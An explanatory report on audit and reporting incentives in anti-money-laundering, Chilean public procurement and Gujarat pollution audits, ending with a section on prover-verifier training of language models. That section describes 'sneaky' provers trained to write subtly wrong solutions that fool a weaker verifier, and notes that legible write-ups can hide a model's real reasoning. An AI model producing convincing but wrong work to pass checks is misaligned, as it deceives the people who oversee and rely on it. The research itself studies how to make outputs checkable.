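Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, measured value by convictions, which banks can't inflate by filing more paper. They combined Europol's counts of reports in 28 countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions up to 2016, since cases take years to reach court. Their basic equation is

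convictions = A × reports^β

where both quantities are per 100,000 people and A is a constant. If β is 1, doubling the reports doubles the convictions. If β is 0.5, doubling the reports raises convictions by about 41 percent, and if β is 0, it makes no difference.

When they pooled all countries and years, β was at most 0.49. But countries differ in their laws and crime, so they also compared each country with itself over time. That raised β to between 0.64 and 0.80 for convictions in each of the next three years. When they also accounted for rising convictions across the EU, β dropped to 0.18 or less and was no longer statistically significant.

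Countries where reports increased also had more convictions, but most of this link may exist because both were rising everywhere. Reports per person grew by almost 240 percent on average between 2006 and 2014, probably far more than laundering did. Jensen and colleagues suspect that political pressure led banks to report more and prosecutors to bring more cases at the same time.

The researchers' result is too imprecise to show that more reports don't help. Their estimate for average convictions over the following three years is 0.18, with a margin of error from about −0.13 to 0.49, so doubling the reports could go with anything from 9 percent fewer convictions to 40 percent more. The researchers had conviction figures for only 179 of 308 possible country-years, and none for France. They also counted the conviction of a small-time launderer the same as that of a cartel's banker, and didn't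 count reports that helped convict someone of tax evasion.

The study did not measure fines, so it can't show why banks filed the extra reports. But compliance officers at several banks told the researchers about "cover-my-ass reports". A shortage of prosecutors could also explain why more reports bring little benefit, and in that case a government could hire more prosecutors instead of discouraging reports. In a 2006 review, which Jensen and colleagues quote, Levi and Reuter found that countries with many reports seriously follow up only a small proportion of them, but couldn't tell whether a lack of investigators was to blame.

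### The Dutch exception

For a while, the Netherlands seemed to show that banks could report less and help the authorities more. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compared the Netherlands with the US after both had given banks more freedom to judge what was suspicious. American banks' reports nearly quadrupled, from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. Dutch reports, excluding money transfers, halved from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Yet Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. The Dutch financial intelligence unit, which screens reports before prosecutors see them, judged 48 percent of the banks' reports to be suspicious.

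Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference mainly to fear. American banks faced fines of tens of millions of dollars in a legal system that relies on harsh penalties. The maximum Dutch fine was €150,000, and prosecutors usually settled for between €175 and €11,250. Dutch officials had also worked out the new reporting criteria with the banks' trade association. These differences fit Takáts's model. But the Dutch unit also had the advantage of being able to check each report against police, tax and social security files. This let it turn a vague report into a useful one, with some loss of privacy.

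The figures were less impressive than they looked. They left out money transfer firms, which filed 88 percent of all Dutch reports in 2007. With those firms included, the total rose that year from 172,873 to 214,040. One reason to exclude them was that two large firms had only just come under the duty to report, but money transfer firms also supplied 90 percent of the cases that the unit judged suspicious. The 2005 reform had also raised the threshold for reporting certain bank transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced reports even if banks had feared large fines. Many of the people convicted by 2007 had probably come to the authorities' attention before the reform, because investigations and trials take time.

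Later data are even less favorable. In Jensen and colleagues' figures, the Netherlands had fewer convictions per report than most of the 21 countries compared. They warn against reading this as a ranking, and the Dutch figure includes "unusual" transactions, a broader category than suspicious ones. More seriously, Couvée writes in *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations* that the total number of Dutch reports doubled within a few years of 2017. Much of the increase came from a rule that made banks report transactions just because they involved a country on an EU blacklist. In one year, banks and other firms filed about 358,000 reports for this reason, and fewer than 1 percent contained possible evidence of a crime.

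The 2005 criteria also included a blacklist, but it had no countries on it in 2009. The later surge in reports came from a fixed rule, not from fear of fines, so it doesn't contradict Takáts. It does show that low fines can't keep reports useful if the rules require useless ones. Some of the earlier restraint may also have been neglect. Vixio's *The Fight Against Money Laundering Needs More Focus, Acknowledges DNB* (2022) reports that the Dutch central bank said it had found serious compliance shortcomings in recent years.

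### Banks that report too little

A bank may have reason to overlook suspicious customers because they pay fees and bring deposits. In Gao and colleagues' model, a strict reporting policy lowers the risk of a fine but drives these customers away. A bank that earns little from its ordinary business therefore has more reason to be lax.

A lax bank may file more reports than a strict one. Suppose a strict bank has 100 suspicious transactions and reports 80 of them. A lax bank reports only 40 percent, but if its reputation attracts 300 suspicious transactions, it files 120 reports. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the lax bank was more cautious.

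Gao and colleagues tested this with American data on reports per person in each county. Counties with less profitable banks and stronger competition for deposits had more reports. Where competition was one standard deviation stronger, reports were about 11 to 16 percent higher. These counties may have had more crime, so the researchers also used the shale gas boom, which brought unexpected deposits to banks with branches near the wells. Reports fell in the counties elsewhere that those banks served. A bank's windfall from distant gas wells shouldn't affect local crime except through the bank's behavior.

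They also found that banks that filed more reports were more likely to be penalized for money laundering later. They take this as evidence against defensive filing, because reports filed only for protection shouldn't predict real violations. But a bank that expects trouble with regulators has good reason to file more reports beforehand, which would produce the same pattern. They also couldn't observe how strict each bank was, so they had to infer it from a statistical model of unreported crimes.

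Each view may be right about different customers of the same bank. The bank could report a shopkeeper's odd cash deposit to protect itself, while overlooking a profitable client who moves millions. The lower fines and fee per report that Takáts proposes would give such a bank even less reason to report the client. A regulator would need to examine a sample of the transactions that the bank did not report.

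### Files on decisions not to report

Many banks already prepare for such an examination. When staff decide that an alert from the monitoring software is harmless, they write a note explaining why. A bank that reports 4 percent of its alerts dismisses 24 for every one it reports, so it could write 24 of these notes for each report it sends to FinCEN.

The notes are performative in that no police officer reads them, but they preserve the bank's reasons, which nobody could otherwise reconstruct after a mistake. Examiners can also use them to tell whether a bank looked into an alert or ignored it, and a short note may save time when the same customer triggers another alert. These uses rarely require a long file on an obviously innocent deposit.

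US law did not require the notes. FinCEN had encouraged them in 2006, and in October 2025 FinCEN and four banking regulators confirmed that they were optional. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (FinCEN, 2025) adds that a short statement is usually enough if a bank still chooses to write one. It also says that a bank needn't report a transaction just because the amount is close to $10,000.

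The guidance also says that banks don't have to do a separate review of every customer they have reported. In October 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks file a new report at least every 90 days if suspicious activity continued, and for years people mistook this for a requirement to do such reviews. Like the surgeons who recorded details that perhaps no rule required, banks had reason to treat a suggestion from their regulator as an order. Money Laundering News' *Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) points out that past guidance had at times been unclear.

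A Treasury official promised to "de-prioritize low-value activity" in FinCEN's announcement (2025). The guidance may not achieve this, because it explicitly leaves the legal requirements unchanged. A bank that stops writing notes on dismissed alerts saves some staff time but loses its best evidence if one of those alerts turns out to involve a drug cartel. American doctors kept writing long notes after Medicare stopped counting the items in them, and banks have a stronger reason to continue because they can still be fined.

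FinCEN has proposed a larger overhaul of the system, and *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. In November 2026, FinCEN also proposed new rules for banks' checks on their customers. The FDIC, a banking regulator, says the wider reform is meant to focus on the greatest threats and reduce unnecessary burdens (FDIC, 2026).

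In September 2026, regulators took a more modest step to address the uncertainty itself. Banks must keep their reports secret from the customers concerned, which can make staff reluctant to ask about a strange transaction. Regulators clarified that a bank may discuss the facts with the customer as long as it doesn't reveal that a report exists, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Agencies clarify banks may contact customers tied to SARs*. A question might alert a real launderer, but it can also clear up an innocent transaction. If a grandmother pays for a car with €20,000 in cash, a short phone call may establish that she had kept her savings at home, and then the bank has nothing to report.

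## Audits of public buyers in Chile and of factories in Gujarat

Much of the evidence from banking consists of national totals, which can't separate the effect of a penalty from other changes at the time. Two studies of audits can isolate the effect of a stricter check, because who faced it was random or nearly random. In Chile, audits led public bodies to buy less competitively. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a reform of pollution audits led factories to pollute less.

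### How Chile chose whom to audit

A Chilean hospital that needs new beds can buy them in two main ways. It can hold an auction on a public website, where it announces in advance how it will score the bids and any qualified firm can compete. Or it can give a direct contract to a supplier it picks, usually after a single quote. A direct contract takes less work, but the purchasing officer must cite one of 21 permitted reasons, such as an emergency. In 2011 and 2012, auctions made up 64 percent of spending in this purchasing system and direct contracts 18 percent, and the government was pressing for more auctions.

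The Comptroller, Chile's national audit office, checks whether public bodies followed the purchasing rules. The state is the principal, the purchasing officer is the agent, and the Comptroller is the verifier.

Simply comparing audited and unaudited bodies would be misleading because the Comptroller prefers to audit large and risky ones. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, avoided this problem by using the Comptroller's own selection rule. The Comptroller gave each body an "importance score" based on its budget, assets, staff and similar measures. For the group of bodies overseen by each of the Comptroller's internal units, a small central team divided the range of scores among medium-risk bodies into three equal bands. Bodies in a higher band were more likely to be audited. Two hospitals with almost the same score could therefore fall on opposite sides of a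 cutoff. Neither knew that the score existed, so neither could adjust its position relative to the cutoff.

A regression discontinuity design compares the bodies just above a cutoff with those just below it. Leaving out the control variables, the equation is

Y = β₀ + τA + β₁X + β₂AX + error

where Y is an outcome, such as the share of spending through auctions, and X is the distance from the cutoff. A is 1 for bodies above the cutoff and 0 for those below. The equation fits a separate trend line on each side, and τ is the jump between the two lines at the cutoff. If nothing else changes abruptly at that point, the audits caused the jump.

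Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an audit by 16 to 19 percentage points, from a base of roughly 12 percent. The auditors looked at contracts from the previous three years. The study measured new purchases during the year of the audit, so it shows what officers did after seeing what auditors look for.

### What the audits changed

The table gives the estimates that correct for bias in the trend lines. The 95 percent intervals follow from the study's standard errors.

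| Outcome | Just below the cutoff | Change above it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending through auctions | 66.6% | −8.9 | −16.0 to −1.8 |
| Spending through auctions with more than three bidders | 32.2% | −8.4 | −15.3 to −1.5 |
| Spending through direct contracts | 12.5% | +7.7 | +2.2 to +13.2 |
| Purchases from suppliers new to the body | 17.2% | −2.6 | −5.9 to +0.7 |
| Purchases from large firms | 30.3% | −7.2 | −11.7 to −2.7 |
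| Purchases from firms in another region | 46.7% | −6.5 | −12.6 to −0.4 |

Spending moved from competitive auctions to direct contracts, nearly all of which needed only one quote. Small and local firms won more of the business. Firms that had sold to the same public body before probably did too, although only some versions of the analysis show this clearly. The result for local firms leaves out public bodies in the capital's region, where most suppliers are local anyway. When those bodies are included, the increase is about half as large and could be due to chance.

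These figures describe the effect of crossing the cutoff, which changed whether a body was audited in only about 18 cases out of 100. If audits explain the whole change at the cutoff, their effect on each of those bodies must be more than five times as large. For auctions, that means a drop of about 49 points, from two-thirds of spending to less than a fifth. This is hard to believe, and Gerardino and colleagues warn that their data are too weak to estimate such effects precisely. The main results also use only the cutoffs where the chance of an audit clearly jumped. With all the cutoffs included, auctions fall by 4.1 points (0.4 to 7.8). The study is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

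The timing supports the view that the audits caused the gap in auction use. Bodies above and below the cutoff used auctions at similar rates for two years before the audits. The gap opened when the audits began and grew during the year. The following year it was about half as large and could have been due to chance. By then, many of the bodies below the cutoff had been audited themselves or had heard about audits of other bodies.

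More than half of the extra direct contracts cited an emergency, the reason officials find easiest to abuse. Spending justified this way rose from 1.4 percent to about 6 percent of the total. Real emergencies shouldn't become more common just above a cutoff in a secret score, unless the audits caused them by taking up officers' time. That seems unlikely, because officers in a later survey reported spending a median of five hours on an audit, and fewer than 4 percent said an audit had ever delayed them so much that they needed an emergency contract.

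### Why auctions looked worse to an auditor

The Comptroller's checklist contains 53 checks for auctions but only 4 to 7 for direct contracts, depending on the size of the purchase. Some of the auction checks are substantive, such as whether the specifications favor one firm. Many others concern paperwork, such as whether the call for bids gives the full name and email address of the officer in charge, and whether every member of the evaluation committee endorsed its report.

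The Comptroller recorded every check during special audits of 105 contracts at 18 public bodies in 2015. The field auditors did not know why they were collecting the extra data, according to *Can Audits Backfire*, the same researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study. On average, auditors made about 19 checks on a direct contract and found 1.8 infractions, compared with 51 checks and 4.5 infractions for a comparable auction. About 90 percent of the difference in checks came from the steps up to the award of the contract, where the two procedures differ most.

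Auctions also seemed twice as likely to lead to a formal investigation (24 percent against 12), but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Of the 213 purchasing officers who answered the later survey, fewer than a fifth thought dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties were very likely after an infraction. But two-thirds expected a reprimand, and 73 percent considered the consequences at least as bad as losing 5 percent of their salary.

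The auctions were run no more carelessly than the direct contracts, though they had more faults in total. Auditors found a fault in about 9 percent of their checks on auctions and 9.5 percent of their checks on direct contracts. For the steps up to the award, the rates were about 10 percent for auctions and 17 percent for direct contracts.

The officers moved away from work that is easy to check. An auction leaves a public record of every bid, while a direct contract with one quote leaves an auditor little evidence of whether the price was fair. The verdict on the price is then unclear, and the officer faces no penalty for that. Chile's audits penalized faults in each recorded step, so officers chose the procedure with fewer steps, whereas American doctors added items to their records because billing rules paid them for each one. A penalty for unclear verdicts would have made direct contracts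 less attractive and might have kept officers using auctions.

### Prices and real value

Whether the shift harmed the public depends largely on what the government got for its money, and the study has little evidence on this. A record that lists "a sack of rice" or "a training workshop in IT" gives no unit price to compare. The researchers could compare prices only for goods measured in units such as liters or kilograms, which made up 7.6 percent of purchases and 2.2 percent of spending.

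Even among these goods, the researchers found no significant overall shift away from auctions, so they estimated the shift for each product and looked at prices in the half where it was largest. In that half, prices were about 10 to 15 percent higher above the cutoff than below it. The bias-corrected estimate was 15 percent, with an interval from 1 to 30 percent. When the researchers used a wider group of public bodies to choose the products, the estimate fell to 9 percent and could have been due to chance. Choosing products by their estimated shift also risks selecting those for which the two groups of buyers happened to differ for other reasons.

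The data don't record quality, so the officers may also have bought better goods at the higher prices. The result may not apply to services, because buyers often find it hard to specify in advance what a good bid would contain, and auctions work less well for such purchases.

Direct contracts can also be good value. Castro, Yarygina and Villalba Ortega, in *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization, Efficiency, and Rent-Seeking*, study Chile's decision to relax the rules on them during the pandemic. They note that more discretion can lower administrative costs and speed up purchasing, but can also invite favoritism. Gerardino and colleagues cite several studies in which giving officials more discretion improved both cost and quality, particularly in countries with capable governments, and Chile has one. But the officials in those studies presumably used their discretion to get a better deal,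 whereas the Chilean officers seem to have used it to avoid infractions. They therefore probably lost some value, although Gerardino and colleagues don't measure the loss for the great majority of spending.

### Correcting the count

In the study's online appendix, the expected number of infractions in a procedure is

E = n × p × ε

where n is the number of steps, p is the chance that the auditor catches a mistake in a step, and ε is the chance that the officer makes one. Suppose officers make a mistake in 10 percent of steps and auditors catch half of the mistakes. An auction with 50 steps then produces 2.5 infractions on average, and a direct contract with 20 steps produces 1.

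The auditor can remove the difference by checking a random 20 of the auction's 50 steps. But the auditor then has only a 20 percent chance of catching a given mistake in an auction, so officers have less reason to be careful at each step. Looking harder at direct contracts wouldn't be enough by itself in this example, because an auditor who caught every mistake in them would still find only 2. If auditors find fewer and fewer additional mistakes as they spend more time on a step, they find the most infractions by spreading their time evenly over all steps. An audit office that wants to find as many infractions as possible therefore has a reason to keep the distortion.

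Gerardino and colleagues also suggest lighter penalties for minor faults in auctions, or more audits of direct contracts and of the bodies that use them heavily. They report that the Comptroller adopted the last idea in response to their findings, but they don't test whether it led buyers to return to auctions.

Another possible correction is to score infractions per step checked. On the 2015 figures, this would remove almost all of the difference between the two procedures. But if every fault counted equally, specifications written to suit one firm would count as one fault in 51 checks, the same as a missing email address. The score would need to give more weight to faults that affect who wins or what the state pays.

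### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The regulator can ban an auditor who files false reports, but an auditor known for strictness may find no clients.

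In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they never took.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran an experiment on all 473 factories subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, which made four changes:

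- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to measure a random 20 percent of the readings again, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

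The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also measured pollution at a sample of these factories, which showed how accurate the reports under the old system were.

The auditors' readings were often false. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories were within the legal limit, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent over the limit. A reading slightly under the limit attracts less suspicion than a very low one, and an auditor who invents a reading saves the cost of taking it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

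The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points (16 to 31), or about 80 percent, but did not eliminate them. Auditors in the treatment group still put 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14 percent there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

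### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers commissioned a separate survey of pollution at factories in both groups. Factories in the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, with a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.41. For the measure of how much oxygen wastewater removes from a river, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter. The factories averaged 191 milligrams per liter, and the legal limit was 30.

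The reduction was mostly in water pollution. The survey measured concentrations, which a factory can lower by adding clean water, but the volume of wastewater did not change, so the rivers received less pollution. The estimate depends a good deal on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 and was barely distinguishable from zero. The extreme readings were probably real, because the same factories had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

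The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from 57 percent to about 60, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of its responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of those to readings over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore put mainly the dirtiest factories at risk of these penalties, and those were the factories that cleaned up.

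Under both systems, around 30 percent of factories filed no audit in a given year. A missing report is an unclear verdict. The official penalty for not filing was closure, but many factories evidently risked it or claimed the rule didn't apply to them. The reform's effect on pollution was smaller among factories that did file, which Duflo and colleagues take as a sign that especially dirty factories did not file under the old system.

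The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. The cost estimate includes the equipment factories installed but not the expense of running it, and the benefit estimate relies on rough figures for the damage pollution does. The experiment also lasted only two years. In a permanent system, auditors would have more time to collude with the engineers who check them.

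### Counting faults and measuring outcomes

Auditors in Chile mostly counted faults in the purchasing process, so an officer could reduce the count by switching to a procedure with fewer steps, even if the state got a worse deal. Auditors in Gujarat measured pollution, the outcome the regulator cared about. Once they had a reason to be honest, a factory's main way to get a better reading was to pollute less.

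Measuring the outcome was not enough by itself, because Gujarat's old system was supposed to measure the same pollutants and its reports were mostly false. Honest auditors weren't enough either. Chile's Comptroller was independent and well funded, and nothing in the study suggests that its auditors invented infractions, but its audits still changed behavior for the worse because they counted the wrong thing.

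An outcome measure can also be evaded. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters only on that day. The unannounced second visits made this riskier for the auditor, whose low reading would look false if the second reading was higher, but the factory faced no penalty for the mismatch.

Audits of government bodies can also improve outcomes. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020), in *Audits and the Quality of Government*, studied Brazilian municipalities that the government had randomly chosen for audit. After the audits, those municipalities provided the same level of public services with fewer workers and chose staff more on merit, and the improvement lasted four to five years. The imbalance in the checklist is therefore a better explanation for Chile's result than public audits in general.

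The Comptroller can't simply copy Gujarat's audits, because no instrument measures whether a training workshop was worth its price. Even the researchers couldn't compare prices for most of Chile's spending. But banks face penalties for transactions they fail to report, and Chile could similarly penalize direct contracts that an officer can't justify. Auditors could take a random sample of direct contracts, ask other firms what they would have charged, and check whether the claimed emergency was real. They could examine fewer contracts this way, because each would take far longer than checking signatures, but an officer couldn't avoid the questions by choosing a procedure with less paperwork.

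## Training language models to give solutions that can be checked

AI developers can train one copy of a language model to give correct answers and another to give correct answers that a weaker model can check, then compare the two. This is close to running the same purchasing office once with auditors and once without, which a government can't do.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison at OpenAI on grade-school math problems. The agent is a strong model, called the prover, and the verifier is a much weaker one. Every problem has a known answer, so the researchers could measure whether a solution was correct separately from whether anyone could tell that it was correct.

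### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Cem Anil and colleagues proposed the prover-verifier game in 2021 and tried it on toy problems. In the OpenAI version, the prover writes a worked solution and the verifier scores how likely the solution is to be right. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

In each round of training, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of both from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then train the prover by reinforcement learning, randomly assigning it one of two roles. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write incorrect solutions that convince it. The round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's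 correct ones. The researchers add these incorrect solutions to the next verifier's training data, so that it learns to reject others like them. Both models restart each round from their original state, and only the mix of training data changes.

The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem in each role. If V is the verifier's score for one solution minus the average for its batch, the rewards are:

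| Role and solution | V above zero | V zero or below |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, right | +V | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −V | −1 |
| Sneaky, right | −V | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong | +V | −1 |

The right-hand column is a penalty for unclear verification. A helpful prover loses a point for a solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average, whether the solution is correct or wrong. It loses less for a wrong solution that is slightly more convincing than average.

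Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because training went better when the reward put convincing the verifier first. They also tried a rule that gave every wrong solution from the helpful prover −2 and every right one the verifier's score, so a right solution always received a higher reward. The two roles then quickly adopted different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of checking the math. They didn't test these solutions on people, so the experiment can't show whether the second rule would have reduced accuracy less.

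### What happened to accuracy and to human checkers

When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, accuracy rose but the solutions grew longer. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) measured the effect on people by giving 75 paid checkers 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and collecting almost 16,000 judgments. The checkers were slower with solutions from the correctness-only model than with those from the original model, and they made nearly twice as many errors. With solutions from the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round, and ended up judging as well as they had with the original model.

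But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the correctness-only model. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved about 60 percent of the problems and the correctness-only model about 80 percent. This difference of about 20 points is the legibility tax.

The verifier also became harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training new sneaky provers against finished verifiers and counting the steps until one succeeded. After the first round, none of the three kinds of attack beat a verifier one hundredth the size of the prover within 8,000 steps. Two of them could still beat a verifier one thousandth the size of the prover until the fifth round.

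The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler too. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In an early round, the prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. Two rounds later, it did the arithmetic correctly but calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5. People seemed to find the later mistakes harder to catch, though this comes from a flawed pilot study. Its ten checkers saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgments.

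Legibility may not be worth the loss in accuracy, even for a user who checks every solution. Suppose the user misjudges 10 percent of the legible model's solutions and 20 percent of the correctness-only model's. Out of 100 problems, the user would accept 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones from the legible model, and 64 right answers and 4 wrong ones from the correctness-only model, because the correctness-only model gets 80 problems right and the legible model gets 60.

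However, people's accuracy with the correctness-only model fell most on problems that the model often got wrong. If the user missed half of the model's wrong answers, they would accept 10 instead of 4. The legible model would then be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

### Why the checkable solutions were less often right

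The reward explains part of the tax. Suppose the prover can use two methods. The first is right 90 percent of the time but always scores below average, so its reward is −1 every time. The second is right only 70 percent of the time but always scores 1 above average. Its reward is 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.4, so training favors it. Effort then moves from getting the answer to making it look right, which is displacement within a single piece of work.

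A very cautious verifier makes this worse. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2025 theoretical paper, studies verifiers guaranteed to reject all faulty reasoning, including kinds that were not in their training data. They do this by accepting only proofs that follow a gold standard, so they also reject sound proofs in an unfamiliar form.

The verifier can also be too weak. When it was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and accuracy suffered. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father was a purely performative record. It included a promise to "define some useful concepts to help better understand about some important concepts" and went on like this at length before giving the answer as 385. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate answers but poor legibility. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poor training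 settings may explain both failures.

Some of the tax may come from the experiment's design. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model given different instructions, so learning to write wrong solutions may have made it worse at writing correct ones. The researchers could also have stopped training the correctness-only model earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to follow. The prover also had to reason and explain in the same text. The researchers suggest letting one model reason in any form and training a second to write up the result, which might reduce or remove the tax.

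### One model solves and another explains

Kim and Lee first train a model, the solver, only to get right answers, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that it is easy to check. The two models divide the work much as a doctor and an AI scribe do.

There is again a sneaky role, in which the translator knows the right answer and must argue for a different one. The translator's objective is the average over all problems of

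R = ½ r(v(t), F) + ½ r(v(t′), W)

Here t is the faithful translation, t′ is the sneaky one, and v is the verifier's score. F is 1 if t keeps the solver's answer and 0 if t changes it. W is 1 if t′ has a wrong answer and 0 if it has the right one. The reward r is always higher when its second input, F or W, is 1, and it then rises with the verifier's score. The faithful translator therefore gets no extra reward for correcting the solver. The verifier's objective is to tell right answers from wrong ones in both kinds of translation.

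In the theoretical version of the game, the verifier commits to a strategy and the translator responds as well as it can. Kim and Lee prove that the players are in equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts every faithful translation with a right answer (completeness).
- The verifier rejects every possible solution with a wrong answer (soundness).

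The theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because it doesn't limit the verifier's ability. A verifier that already had every answer could meet the last two conditions by checking only the final number, and the translator could then omit the explanation. Any pressure to explain therefore has to come from the verifier's weakness. This may also help explain why Kirchner and colleagues got poor legibility from a verifier as large as the prover.

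In the experiment, the solver got 57.0 percent of 1,024 test problems right, and 56.9 percent of the translated solutions were right. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time. When Kim and Lee trained a single prover by a method close to the original game, it solved 22.3 percent of the problems. All these models started from Llama 2, an open model from 2023 that solved 9.6 percent before this training.

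The single prover's low score is a poor estimate of the tax, because Kim and Lee changed several details of the original method and stopped after four rounds. The absolute figures are also out of date, since *Discover and Prove* (2026) reports that leading models now solve almost every problem in the standard grade-school benchmark.

### Does the tax disappear?

The tax disappears when measured by accuracy. But the translator receives the solver's final answer with instructions to end with it, so it can keep that answer mostly by copying. Writing an explanation that lets someone else confirm the answer is harder, and Kim and Lee didn't test with people whether the translator's explanations do this.

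One of their examples gives some reason for doubt. A librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. Before training, the faithful translator wrote out the sum 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, its solution gave 42 books for the first day and 126 for the second, then skipped the addition and gave the answer 168. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps and ends with 126. The shorter explanation therefore leaves out the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. A reader can supply that step here, but might not be able to in a harder problem. A single example can't show how often this happens.

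The reward used in training also differs from the one in the theorem. The translator writes four versions of each solution. A faithful version that the verifier scores below average loses 2 points, whether or not the solver was right. If the solver was wrong, a version that scores above average loses points equal to its standardized score, which can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four. So even when the solver was wrong, the translator gets a higher reward for being slightly more convincing than average than for being less convincing.

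The tax may therefore now take the form of solutions that the translator can't make checkable but that still count as accurate because the final number is right. To find them, Kim and Lee would need to report how many of the roughly 583 right answers came with an explanation that a checker could confirm. A benchmark used in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) would help, because its artificial math problems let a program check the reasoning as well as the answer.

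A good translation can also hide how the solver worked. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution from an account of the model's actual reasoning. A user who only needs the answer may not care about the difference, but a safety researcher looking for signs of bad intentions would.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Failed translations are easier to see in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap. Writing Lean proofs is also a much harder test of the solver-translator approach than an arithmetic problem about library books.

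*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 undergraduate and 100 doctoral-level problems in mathematical analysis. GLM-5.1 wrote correct proofs in ordinary language for 90 of the undergraduate problems and 75 of the doctoral ones. In Lean, it solved one undergraduate problem and no doctoral ones, even with 32 attempts at each. GPT-5.5 did best in Lean, solving 16 undergraduate and 5 doctoral problems with eight attempts at each. The models often cited theorems that don't exist in Lean's library or left proofs unfinished. GPT-5.5 graded the ordinary-language proofs, perhaps too generously, but that could hardly account for such a large gap between those results and the Lean results.

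In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google, tested the translation step separately. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro correct ordinary-language proofs of olympiad problems and asked it to translate them into Lean. With 128 attempts, it succeeded on 20 percent of the easier problems and 3.3 percent of the harder ones. It had the same success rates without the proofs, so almost all the difficulty was in the translation.

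The result was very different for Kung and colleagues' full system, which can respond to Lean's error messages and break a proof into smaller parts. Without any ordinary-language proofs to start from, it solved 83.3 percent of the easier problems and 56.7 percent of the harder ones. It also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a university competition, in a total of 822 minutes, while two other systems took 2,682 and 3,889 minutes. So developers can use more computing time to avoid much of the loss in accuracy from requiring checkable proofs, and better methods reduce the time needed.

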